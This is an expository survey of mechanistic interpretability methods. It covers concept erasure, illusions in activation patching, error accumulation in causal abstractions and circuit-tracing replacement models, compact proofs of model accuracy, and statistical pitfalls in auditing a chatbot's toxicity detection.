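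The following numbers are invented. Suppose 80 percent of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 20 percent of those without one. One coordinate of the embedding records the diagnosis as 0 or 10, and another records the tube. Apart from a constant shift, LEACE turns the first coordinate into these values and makes the second the same for everyone:

| | No tube | Tube |
|---|---|---|
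| Healthy lung | 0 | −6 |
| Collapsed lung | 10 | 4 |

Patients with and without a tube now both average 2, so the guarantee holds. But among patients with the same diagnosis, those with a tube have values 6 lower, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can identify them.

Erasing the tube separately within each diagnosis would leave every healthy lung at 0 and every collapsed one at 10. The overall averages would then be 8 with a tube and 2 without, which breaks the original guarantee. He et al. prove more generally that if the task and the concept are associated, a representation can be linearly guarded both overall and within each task label only if it loses its linear signal for the task.

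In tests on four vision models and 85 pairs of facial attributes, the attribute that LEACE erased remained readable among images with the same task label for all four models. On hospital X-rays, tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though an attacker who saw only the erased embeddings did worse at detecting tubes than a guess based on the diagnosis alone. A variant of LEACE that erases within each task label recovered most of the lost accuracy on the diagnosis and leaked about as much within labels as LEACE did.

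The same example complicates amnesic probing. Before erasure, the diagnosis coordinate differed by 10 between healthy and collapsed lungs. After erasure, it is only 4 higher for a collapsed lung with a tube than for a healthy lung without one, so with some noise the diagnosis becomes less accurate. An analyst might conclude that the model had relied on the tube, but the model may have used only the diagnosis coordinate, which before erasure depended only on the diagnosis.

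### Deeper networks and retrained probes

A deep network can undo a linear erasure in its next layer. In the quadrant example, two ReLU neurons are enough:

$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \text{ReLU}(-x_1 - x_2) = |x_1 + x_2|.$$

The result is 2 when the signs agree and 0 when they differ, so a linear probe on the next layer would find the concept again. In a transformer, attention can also bring the concept back from other token positions if the analyst erased it at only one. Later components can hide an erasure's effect too, through self-repair.

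Belrose and colleagues acknowledge that guardedness limits a model only if the classifier family is expressive enough relative to the model. They point to evidence that networks mostly encode features linearly, which would make linear erasure sufficient in practice. They also introduced concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer in turn, removing any linear trace that one layer rebuilds before it reaches the next. But a layer can still use the concept within its own computation, and the final choice of token can still reveal the concept, as the quadrant classifier did.

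Retraining a probe after an ablation tests something different from reusing the old one. In the example with $z$ and $n$, the original probe's score becomes constant after the first projection, but a retrained probe can still reach 75 percent. A drop in the original toxicity probe's performance after ablating ten heads therefore shows that the probe's direction lost its signal, but the layer may still contain the information. A successful retrained probe, like i-Algebra's selection operator, shows only what a new probe could extract.

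A retrained probe's failure can also be uninformative. He and colleagues point out that a linear probe trained on the same data used to fit LEACE must end up at chance. Testing the probe on new data shows whether the erasure generalises, but not whether it holds against nonlinear classifiers or on subsets of the inputs.

### When a found direction controls the output

An analyst can patch a direction instead of erasing it, by replacing only the activation's component along that direction with its value from another prompt. If the output changes as expected, the direction seems to carry the concept. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this inference can fail.

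Their simplest case is a network with three hidden neurons that returns its input unchanged. For input $x$, the neurons hold $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is the third neuron plus twice the second. Only the third neuron carries the input to the output. The first is called disconnected because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is called dormant because it would affect the output but is always 0.

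Suppose we patch the direction halfway between the first two neurons, taking its value from a run with input 5 and inserting it into a run with input 1. The hidden state changes from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if we had replaced the third neuron. But replacing the first two neurons completely gives $(5, 0, 1)$, and the output stays at 1. The patch uses variation in the disconnected neuron to activate the dormant one, which the network never does by itself.

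Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it produces a chosen output, to look for a direction encoding which of the two names came first. They ran one search on the hidden neurons of the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to play little part in the task. At least three quarters of the dimensions in that space are disconnected, because 3,072 neurons feed only 768 outputs. They ran the other search on the residual stream after layer 8.

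| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that the name movers cannot read | 127.5% |

The direction in the MLP lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, and replacing the MLP's whole activation slightly favored the original answer. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found directions with an even stronger effect. They also found similar directions for facts, such as one that makes GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. These directions help explain why a known method for editing facts works even on layers that do not seem to store them.

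### The dispute over the illusion

Several of the researchers who developed DAS objected to the word "illusion". Their paper, *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), argues that real activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction may also contain a disconnected part. In the toy network, everyone agrees that the third neuron's direction is the correct one. When Wu, Geiger and colleagues removed its disconnected part, the patch kept only 20 percent of its effect, so the test rejected that direction.

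This figure depends on the length of the remaining vector, which Wu and colleagues left shorter than 1, although a patch along a direction uses a vector of length 1. With the correct length, the patch keeps its full effect, contrary to a footnote in the reply. But the supposedly illusory direction then keeps its full effect too, up from 40 percent with the shorter vector. The test therefore cannot separate the two directions in the toy network with either length, which supports Wu and colleagues' broader point. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the connected part has up to 768 dimensions instead of one.

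Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments. They regard the MLP result as a failure to find anything, because the direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so three with this much effect would together flip the answer. Wu and colleagues also object that, in the factual experiment, DAS trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. This is a serious weakness, since such a direction may not work for any other facts. The Mary-and-John experiment avoids this problem because it used new names and sentence templates for testing.

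The disagreement is partly about what counts as a component. Makelov and colleagues admit that the toy network's illusory direction looks faithful after a rotation of the hidden neurons. They assume that an MLP is a meaningful unit, and that an MLP next to almost any circuit is unlikely to contain two strong signals that cancel exactly. They advise searching in bottlenecks such as the residual stream and checking how other components write to and read from the direction.

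### Comparing the part with the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose patching the whole activation as a reference, because that step involves no training. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the activation between two inputs, and $w$ the gradient of the output. To first order, patching a direction $d$ of length 1 changes the output by

$$e(d) = (w^\top d)(\Delta^\top d).$$

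The effects of patching each direction in a full perpendicular set add up to the effect of patching the whole hidden state. Some of the directions can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the others have a negative combined effect. In the toy network, the illusory direction and the third neuron each have an effect of 4, and the remaining perpendicular direction has an effect of −4. The total is 4, the same as the effect of patching the whole hidden state.

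This calculation also shows that the comparison exposes the problem only if the analyst chooses the right component. The illusory direction has a larger effect than the first two neurons, whose effect is 0, but not than the whole hidden layer. In Makelov and colleagues' experiment, the direction in the MLP clearly fails the comparison, with an effect of 46.7 percent against −8 percent for the whole MLP. But even the direction in the residual stream, which they consider faithful, has an effect 17 percentage points higher than that of the whole residual stream.

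Patching a trained direction often has a larger effect than patching the whole state, and Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of this excess to the training objective. On CausalGym, a benchmark for these methods, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole state. For movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained with the usual loss moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire last state before the output. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. A larger effect is therefore not evidence that a direction isolates a concept better.

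A stricter test is whether later steps use the new value as the concept would require. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models to track a state through a series of moves. They then edited the stored state and checked whether the model applied the next move to the edited state. One model did so in 80 percent of cases for one set of rules and 91 percent for another, compared with about 2 percent after random edits of the same rank. When they changed the next move, the result changed accordingly, so the edit had changed the state the model computed from and not just its answer.

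Common steering vectors failed a weaker version of this test. Shih and colleagues tested a Qwen and a Llama model, each on one task where steering worked well, such as translating English words into Spanish. The vectors were 77 and 26 times as large as the typical natural change in activation at the layer where they were added. Inserting the natural activation at that layer alone achieved less than 2 percent of the gain from inserting it at that layer and every later one. The steering vectors changed the models' answers without recreating the state from which the models normally compute those answers.

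## Do small errors stay small when a model is simplified in stages?

Researchers rarely reduce a neural network to a plain description in one step. They might replace the network with a circuit, summarise the circuit as a short algorithm, and then describe the algorithm in words. Each step simplifies the previous result and may add a small error. The chain is exact if every step is exact. Otherwise, the total error depends on how the analyst measures it and on whether later parts of the model amplify earlier errors.

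### Matching under interventions

A simple model is a causal abstraction of a detailed one if the two still match after corresponding interventions. The definition needs two translations. The map $\tau$ turns a state of the detailed model into a state of the simple one, and the map $\omega$ does the same for interventions. In the exact version that Geiger and colleagues use,

$$\tau(\text{Solve}(M_I)) = \text{Solve}(M^*_{\omega(I)})$$

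for every intervention $I$ that $\omega$ covers. Here $M_I$ is the detailed model after the intervention, $M^*$ is the simple model, and Solve returns the values that a model's variables take. Intervening on the detailed model and translating the result has to give the same answer as translating the intervention and applying it to the simple model. Mathematicians draw the two routes as a diagram and say that it commutes when both lead to the same place.

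Suppose a network outputs the sum of two neurons' values, $n_1$ and $n_2$. A simpler model has one variable, $S = n_1 + n_2$, and outputs $S$. Setting the neurons to 4 and 1 gives an output of 5, and so does setting $S$ to 5. If the network output $n_1 + 2n_2$ instead, setting the neurons to $(4,1)$ would give 6 and setting them to $(1,4)$ would give 9. Both interventions translate to $S = 5$, so no model that uses only $S$ could match both outputs.

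The same ambiguity occurs in medicine when a diet changes total cholesterol, which includes LDL and HDL, because different diets can change the two differently. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, therefore require the modeller to specify which low-level interventions implement each high-level one, and with what probabilities.

Exact abstractions compose, as Paul Rubenstein and others proved in 2017 and Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern proved for a stricter definition in 2019. If a circuit matches the network and an algorithm matches the circuit, translating twice shows that the algorithm matches the network. The result covers only interventions that both steps can translate. If the first step covers ten ablations and the second covers the counterparts of only five, the chain's guarantee holds for those five.

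### Two air conditioners

Most simplifications of real systems are inexact. Rischel and Weichwald use a model of two air conditioners and a thermometer, each with a scale from 1 to 100, to show how the errors can grow. If both air conditioners are set to 100, the probability of temperature $n$ is proportional to $1/n^2$. If only the first is set to 100, it is proportional to $1/n^3$, and otherwise to $1/100^n$.

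One simplification removes the second machine's influence on the temperature and keeps the average effect of the first. A further simplification removes the first machine's influence too. The table shows what each model predicts when someone sets both machines to 100. Its percentages follow from the paper's formulas, although the paper prints 0.01 percent where the table has 1.2 percent.

| Prediction | Full model | Second machine removed | Both removed |
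|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature above 1 | 39% | 17% | 1.2% |
| Temperature of 4 or more | 17% | 3.5% | 0.03% |

A common measure of the difference between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x) \ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

which averages the log ratio of their probabilities over outcomes drawn from the reference distribution $p$. The first simplification has a divergence of 0.22 and the second a divergence of 0.39, which add up to 0.61. The divergence between the full model and the final one is 1.52.

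Call the three models' predictions $p$, $q$ and $r$. A short calculation, which the paper does not include, shows where the excess comes from:

$$D(p\,\|\,r) = D(p\,\|\,q) + \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{r(x)}.$$

The last term has the same log ratio as $D(q\,\|\,r)$ but weights it by $p$ instead of $q$. For temperatures of 4 or more, $q$ and $r$ differ by a factor of about 100. Such temperatures are rare under the middle model, so this difference gets little weight in the second step. They are five times as likely under the full model, so the average log ratio rises from 0.39 with the middle model's weights to 1.30 with the full model's.

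In general, the errors at each stage place no bound on the total error. Suppose $x$ ranges over the positive integers, with $p$ proportional to $1/x^2$, $q$ to $1/x^3$ and $r$ to $1/2^x$. The divergences from $p$ to $q$ and from $q$ to $r$ are both finite, but the divergence from $p$ to $r$ is infinite. This is because the log ratio of $q$ to $r$ grows roughly in proportion to $x$. Weighted by $1/x^3$, it produces terms of about $1/x^2$, whose sum is finite. Weighted by $1/x^2$, it produces terms of about $1/x$, whose sum is infinite. Rischel and Weichwald adapt this construction to finite ranges and prove that two steps can each have an arbitrarily small divergence while the total is arbitrarily large.

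### A measure that adds up

Rischel and Weichwald measure error with the Jensen–Shannon distance instead. If a fair coin flip determines which of two models an outcome is drawn from, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is the number of bits of information that the outcome gives about the flip. The distance is the square root of this divergence, and it ranges from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions that never overlap. The error of a simplification is the largest distance under any high-level intervention.

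With this measure, the two air-conditioner steps have errors of 0.20 and 0.22, and the chain has an error of 0.37, which is less than their sum. Rischel and Weichwald prove that a chain's error never exceeds the sum of its steps' errors. The proof needs two properties:

- The distance obeys the triangle inequality, so going from $p$ to $r$ directly is never longer than going through $q$.
- Processing two distributions in the same way never moves them further apart. The second simplification's translation therefore cannot enlarge the first one's error.

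The KL divergence never grows when two distributions are translated in the same way, but it violates the triangle inequality. Measures based on distances between outcomes can satisfy the triangle inequality and still grow under translation. For example, converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit turns a gap of 1 degree into one of 1.8 degrees, so an error measured in degrees grows even though the models haven't changed. Such measures still compose if the translations never increase distances.

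The square root is needed too. Squaring the three errors above gives divergences of about 0.04 and 0.05 for the steps and 0.14 for the total, which again exceeds the sum of the steps.

The sum rule lets an analyst compare each simplification with the previous model instead of the original, but the bound weakens with every step. Ten steps with an error of 0.1 each give a combined bound of 1, which is the largest possible distance and therefore uninformative. The distance also treats all errors between outcomes alike, so mistaking 1 degree for 2 counts as much as mistaking it for 100. Rischel and Weichwald accept this because weighting the outcomes requires knowing how people will use the model. An analyst looking for one dangerous output knows this, and may prefer a weighted measure with stricter conditions.

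### Correct links in a wrong explanation

The sum rule covers successive simplifications of a whole model, but not successive causal links within one simplification. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023) give a counterexample in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*. In the original model, $X$ affects $Y$, and $Z$ depends on both. The simplified model keeps the links from $X$ to $Y$ and from $Y$ to $Z$ but drops the direct link from $X$ to $Z$. Both remaining links can have zero error even though the predicted effect of $X$ on $Z$ is wrong.

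For example, let $X$ be a fair coin, and let $Y$ and $Z$ each copy $X$ directly. In the simplified model, $Y$ still copies $X$, but $Z$ is an independent coin flip. Setting $X$ has the same effect on $Y$ in both models, and setting $Y$ leaves $Z$ at 50–50 in both. But setting $X$ determines $Z$ in the original and has no effect on it in the simplified model, so the two distributions of $Z$ are a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.56 apart.

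A transformer's residual stream lets information bypass the links in an explanation. An analyst could therefore confirm every link and still miss the route that the model uses.

Joint interventions cause a similar problem. Suppose $Z$ is 1 when two coins differ and 0 when they match, and a simplified model replaces $Z$ with a random coin flip. Setting either coin alone leaves $Z$ at 50–50 in both models, but setting both coins determines $Z$ only in the original. Zennaro and colleagues conclude that tests of single links cannot replace tests of their combinations. With ten high-level variables, there are 57,002 ways to choose one group to set and a separate group to observe.

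Zero error can also mean that an explanation is empty. Zennaro and colleagues give an example in which a laboratory simplifies a model of smoking and lung cancer. A two-variable version has an error of 0.385, while a version reduced to a single constant has an error of 0, because a constant makes no predictions that could be wrong. They therefore also measure information loss, which compares the original model's predictions with the predictions you get by translating up to the simple model and back down again. This measure also obeys the sum rule, and it penalises the constant version.

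Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, bring the various definitions of causal abstraction into one framework. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics about how processes combine. In their account, a model answers queries, such as how the output changes when someone sets a certain variable. For each high-level query $Q_H$ and its low-level counterpart $Q_L$, an abstraction must satisfy

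$$\tau \circ Q_L = Q_H \circ \tau,$$

where $\circ$ means applying the operation on the right first.

Lorenz and Tull also define a stricter kind of abstraction, component-level abstraction, which matches each mechanism of the simple model with part of the detailed one. The simplified coin model would fail this test because its rule for $Z$ uses only $Y$, while the original mechanism for $Z$ needs $X$. Exact matches of this kind combine into a match for the whole model, since the connections in the simple model correspond to real connections in the detailed one. For bounds on inexact matches, they refer to Rischel and Weichwald.

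### From faithful parts to a faithful whole

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, apply these ideas directly to explanations of neural networks. They separate a model's syntax, the diagram of its parts and their connections, from its semantics, the functions that the parts compute. An analyst can explain a part by its place in the diagram or by its observed behaviour. Their definition requires the two explanations to agree:

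$$I_S = I_C \circ [\![\cdot]\!],$$

where $I_S$ assigns explanations to parts of the diagram, $[\![\cdot]\!]$ gives each part its function, and $I_C$ assigns explanations to functions. A head that an analyst labels "copies names" because of its position in a circuit must also copy names when tested.

Agreement alone permits useless explanations, since "a mathematical function" is an accurate label for every part. Gauderis and colleagues therefore add compositional faithfulness. Someone who has only the explanation must be able to rebuild each part's function to within a tolerance $\epsilon$:

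$$d\bigl([\![f]\!],\, I_C^*(I_S(f))\bigr) \le \epsilon,$$

where $I_C^*$ turns an explanation back into a function and $d$ measures the difference between two functions. They state that rebuilding the individual parts "necessarily recovers global behaviour" when the parts are combined. This is true when $\epsilon$ is zero. With a positive tolerance, the result also depends on how the parts respond to errors in their inputs.

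The following bound is a standard calculation that their main text does not include. Let $f$ be a layer and $g$ its reconstruction. Let $x$ be the activation in the real model, and $y$ the activation after reconstructing all the earlier layers. If $f$ amplifies differences by at most a factor $L$, then

$$|f(x) - g(y)| \le |f(x) - f(y)| + |f(y) - g(y)| \le L\,|x-y| + \epsilon.$$

Each layer multiplies the existing error by up to $L$ and adds up to $\epsilon$. After $n$ layers the error is at most

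$$\epsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{n-1}).$$

With a tolerance of 0.01 per layer and ten layers, the bound varies enormously:

| Amplification per layer ($L$) | Largest possible error after ten layers |
|---|---|
| ½ | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 10.23 |

The last figure is attainable. If each of the ten layers doubles its input, and each reconstruction doubles its input and adds 0.01, the final outputs differ by exactly 10.23. The first layer's error alone contributes 5.12, about half of the total, because nine later layers double it. Accuracy therefore matters most in the early layers when a network amplifies errors. If each layer halves errors instead, the last layer matters most because errors from earlier layers shrink on the way through.

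Whether the bound above holds also depends on the inputs used to measure the tolerance. Gauderis and colleagues allow $d$ to cover only naturally occurring data, but the bound requires each reconstruction to be accurate at $y$, an activation that the real model may never produce. Splitting the error into $|f(x)-g(x)|$ and $|g(x)-g(y)|$ instead requires accuracy only on natural activations, but the limit on amplification must then hold for the reconstruction $g$. In either case, the accuracy of each part on ordinary data does not by itself guarantee that the whole is accurate.

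Gauderis and colleagues use a different tolerance for compressive refinement, an operation that rewrites a model as simpler parts without changing what it computes. Their tolerance applies to the whole model's function, so the measured error already includes any amplification inside the model. If the error measure obeys the triangle inequality, two successive refinements, each with a tolerance of 0.01, produce a model that differs from the original by at most 0.02.

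### Replacement models and attribution graphs

Anthropic's researchers encountered this kind of error growth in language models. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced a model's MLPs with a more readable substitute called a cross-layer transcoder. It consists of features, most of which are inactive on any given token. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The reconstructed MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

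$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ contains the activities of the features that read from layer $\ell'$, and the matrices $W$ determine what they write. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty for using many features. The largest transcoder had 10 million features for a small 18-layer model, and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

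Running the model with these reconstructions in place of its MLPs gives the replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of test prompts. This test was harder than predicting ordinary text because it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. Ameisen and colleagues report that reconstruction errors can compound across layers. They trained the transcoder only on activations from the original model, but in the replacement model it processes activations changed by its own earlier errors.

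To study a particular prompt, they therefore build a local replacement model. At each layer and token position, they add back the difference between the real MLP output and its reconstruction, and they freeze the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values from the original run. The resulting model reproduces every activation and logit exactly.

An exact match on one prompt does not show that the two models use the same mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues compare the match to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point and diverges from it further away. The correction terms would make the outputs match even if the features were random, since a worse reconstruction would require larger corrections.

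An attribution graph shows how the local replacement model computes its output. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the possible outputs and the corrections, which Ameisen and colleagues call error nodes. Each connection's weight is the source node's activity times its direct linear effect on the target node. A feature's incoming weights add up to its input before the activation threshold, much as complete attributions add up to a change in output. Error nodes have no incoming connections, so the graph shows what they influence but not what produced them. *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, the documentation of an open-source tool for making these graphs, also lists error nodes among the sources of influence.

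Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The graph completeness score is the share of incoming connections that start at features or tokens instead of error nodes, with connections weighted more heavily when their targets matter more for the output. (It is unrelated to attribution completeness and circuit completeness.) The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that runs from the prompt's tokens through features instead of starting at error nodes.

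The replacement score is stricter than the graph completeness score because unexplained influence accumulates along a path. Suppose a graph is five steps deep, and every node receives 90 percent of its input from features or tokens and 10 percent from error nodes. The graph completeness score is 0.9. Tracing the output back to the prompt keeps 90 percent of the influence at each step, so the replacement score is $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$.

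A graph must be simplified further before people can read it. A short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a pruning algorithm keeps the nodes and connections that most influence the output. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes, and the graph then explains 20 percent less of the behaviour. The researchers then group similar features by hand and label the groups. The local replacement model matches the original exactly, but that guarantee does not extend to the pruned and labelled version.

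Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by changing features in the original model. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59 has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 made the model answer 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the approximate size but added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should make it add 6 to 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91. Across their prompts, the effects generally agreed qualitatively with the graphs, with some deviations.

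Like the graphs, these tests keep attention patterns fixed, so they cannot reveal a mechanism that works by redirecting attention. In one example, the model has to complete the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group" after the letter N. The word "National" has little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly through attention, which the method does not explain.

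### Proofs that assume the worst

Error nodes make an explanation exact on one prompt but provide no guarantee for others. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead use an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs. They assume that every unexplained part does the most harm possible, which they call pessimal ablation. Li and Janson's optimal ablation, by contrast, looks for the least harmful replacement.

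The test case was a set of 151 trained transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. Each model reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. Their average accuracy was 99.92 percent. The models attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

Each proof has two parts. A program calculates a minimum accuracy from the model's weights, and a mathematical argument shows that the program never overstates the accuracy of any model of this type. The proof's length is essentially the number of operations the program performs. Running the model on all 16.8 million inputs gives its exact accuracy but takes about 141 trillion operations.

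A shorter proof uses the fact that the output is a sum of contributions from separate paths through the model. This lets Gross and colleagues check only sequences with at most three different numbers, because correct answers on the relevant ones imply a correct answer on a sequence with four. Even shorter proofs also use the details of how the model attends and copies.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
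|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Separate the paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Same, without the averaging step | 2 million | 34.9% |

The averaging step shows how understanding a model makes a bound less pessimistic. Suppose an output is $f + g$, where $f = y$ and $g = -y + z$, with $y$ between 0 and 10 and $z$ either −0.1 or 0.1. The true minimum is −0.1. Minimising the two parts separately gives 0 for $f$ and −10.1 for $g$, a total of −10.1. This bound is too low because it uses $y = 0$ in one part and $y = 10$ in the other, which cannot both hold. The average of $g$ over $z$ is $-y$, and moving it into the first part leaves $y - y = 0$ there and only $z$ in the second. The separate minima are then 0 and −0.1, which add up to the true minimum.

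Small errors can make the guarantee worthless when Gross and colleagues don't know how the errors combine. The model's attention scores come from a product of four matrices. A single pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, accounts for almost all of this product, so a rank-one approximation of the whole product introduces little error. But if they approximate each matrix separately and assume the worst about how the errors combine, the bound on the total error is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guaranteed accuracy becomes trivial.

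In the worst case, each matrix's error points in exactly the direction that the next matrix amplifies most. Real errors seldom align this closely. These models' internal vectors have 32 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a dot product of only about 0.18 of the maximum. Multiplying the matrices would reveal the actual error, but short proofs are meant to avoid such calculations. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why a network's errors do not compound.

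More faithful explanations led to better guarantees. Among equally long proofs that approximated attention with one pattern, the guaranteed accuracy tended to be higher for models in which that pattern was more dominant. A low guaranteed accuracy is harder to interpret, because it may come from a poor explanation or from a good one whose remaining errors the proof has to treat too pessimistically.

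Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with heuristic guarantees about typical behaviour. In the ten-layer example without amplification, independent errors of about 0.01 that are equally likely to be positive or negative would typically total about 0.03, instead of the worst-case 0.1. This estimate assumes that the errors are independent, which may not be true in a trained network. For instance, the backup heads in GPT-2 small respond to changes in the name movers, so errors in reconstructing the name movers could cause further errors in the backups.

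## How can a chain of valid steps mislead an auditor?

An auditor's conclusion usually rests on several operations, each correct under its own conditions. If the auditor keeps track of the results but not the conditions, the conclusion can be wrong even though no step contains a mistake. The auditor reports that conclusion to people who did not do the analysis, such as a regulator or a company deciding whether to release a model.

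### One audit from question to report

Suppose a company commissions the toxicity analysis of the ten heads to learn which parts of its chatbot detect toxic text and whether a monitor on those parts would catch the chatbot's failures. This example adds some invented details to that analysis. The auditor trains the probe after layer 12 and chooses the ten heads from the 144 heads in the layers up to that point.

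| Step | What the auditor found | Claim carried forward | Condition dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | A classifier on layer 12 recognises toxic comments with 95 percent accuracy | The probe's score is the chatbot's own judgement | Model: the first 12 layers plus a new classifier |
| Attribution | Ten heads score highest relative to neutral comments | These heads detect toxicity | Baseline: one set of neutral comments |
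| Ablation | Replacing the ten heads' outputs with averages lowers the probe's score | Toxicity detection depends on these heads | Intervention: all ten at once, with average values |
| Average | The mean drop is 70 percent over 500 comments | The heads account for 70 percent of detection | Inputs: toxic comments that the chatbot had recognised |

The auditor reports that ten heads carry out 70 percent of the chatbot's toxicity detection and recommends monitoring them. Even if every figure in the second column is correct, the recommendation does not follow.

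The chatbot may not use the information that the probe detects, as Palit and colleagues found for some of the features that fed their toxicity probe. If the neutral comments used as the baseline were all formal, a head that responds to slang would score highly, because the baseline would lack slang as well as toxicity. A different type of ablation could change the 70 percent figure, and interactions among the ten heads could prevent the auditor from dividing it among them.

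The most serious problem is that the average drop can hide differences between types of insult. Suppose 400 of the comments contain direct insults, with a drop of 85 percent, and 100 contain coded insults, with a drop of 10 percent. The mean drop is 70 percent, but a monitor on these heads would miss most coded insults. The company also asked about failures, and the sample contains none.

### Choosing and testing on the same prompts

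The auditor may also have used the same 500 comments to choose the ten heads and to measure their effect. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of statistical methods, uses the term "double dipping" for selecting a question and answering it with the same data. The economist Tjalling Koopmans warned about the practice in 1949, and it remains common in neuroscience, genomics and ecology.

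If none of the 144 heads has any effect and the auditor tests each one at the 5 percent level, about seven will appear to have one by chance. With independent tests, the probability of at least one false finding is 99.9 percent. The measured effects of the selected heads will also be too large. The ten highest of 144 purely random measurements average almost two standard errors above zero. If the auditor measured the same ten heads on new prompts, their average would be about zero.

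The auditor can remove this bias by choosing the heads on one set of prompts and testing them on another. Or the auditor can divide the 5 percent threshold by 144 and accept only results with p-values below about 0.035 percent. This Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of even one false finding at or below 5 percent.

Some misleading results survive both remedies. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. Without a correction for multiple tests, the analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The 2025 paper runs a similar test on BERT, a language model, after replacing its trained weights with random ones. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, several measurements of the random network's activity correlated with whether the review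 was positive. A correction would remove those weak correlations. But a probe also predicted sentiment better than chance, and it would still do so on new prompts, because even a random network passes on some information about the words it receives. The probe's accuracy is therefore not evidence that the network learned to recognise sentiment.

The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on randomised versions of the network. With 20 randomised versions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 5 percent. This test suits a chain because an auditor can run the whole chain on each randomised network without knowing which steps preserve their guarantees. It is also a weak test, as the paper acknowledges. Passing shows only that the trained network differs from a randomised one, which many wrong explanations would also predict.

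### Testing while the evidence comes in

Auditors often watch a test while it runs, stop when the result looks clear, or search for failures and then test more cases like them. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes statistical guarantees that remain valid under all three practices.

The auditor first declares a target, which consists of a distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$, a distribution of interventions $\Pi$, and a score $Y$ between 0 and 1. The score could record, for example, whether a circuit and the full model give the same answer. The quantity to estimate is the average score over the whole target:

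$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X,I)\sim\mathcal{D}\times\Pi}\,[Y(X,I)].$$

If the auditor fixes the number of runs $n$ in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval around the measured average that contains $\theta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Its half-width is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

An interval with a half-width of 0.02 at 95 percent confidence takes about 4,600 runs. The 95 percent guarantee fails if the auditor keeps checking and stops when the result looks favourable. With enough checks, at least one interval will miss the true value, even if each is computed correctly.

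A confidence sequence solves this problem with a series of intervals that, with 95 percent probability, all contain $\theta$. Asiaee's simplest version divides the 5 percent error allowance among all possible sample sizes, which makes every interval wider. By the paper's formula, a half-width of 0.02 then requires about 31,000 runs, almost seven times as many.

A second version needs far fewer runs when the scores vary little. For each possible value $m$ of the average, a hypothetical gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on whether the next score will be above or below $m$. If $m$ is the true average, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 units. The method therefore rules out every $m$ whose gambler has reached 20 units. In Asiaee's experiments, this cut the number of runs by a factor of 10 to 30.

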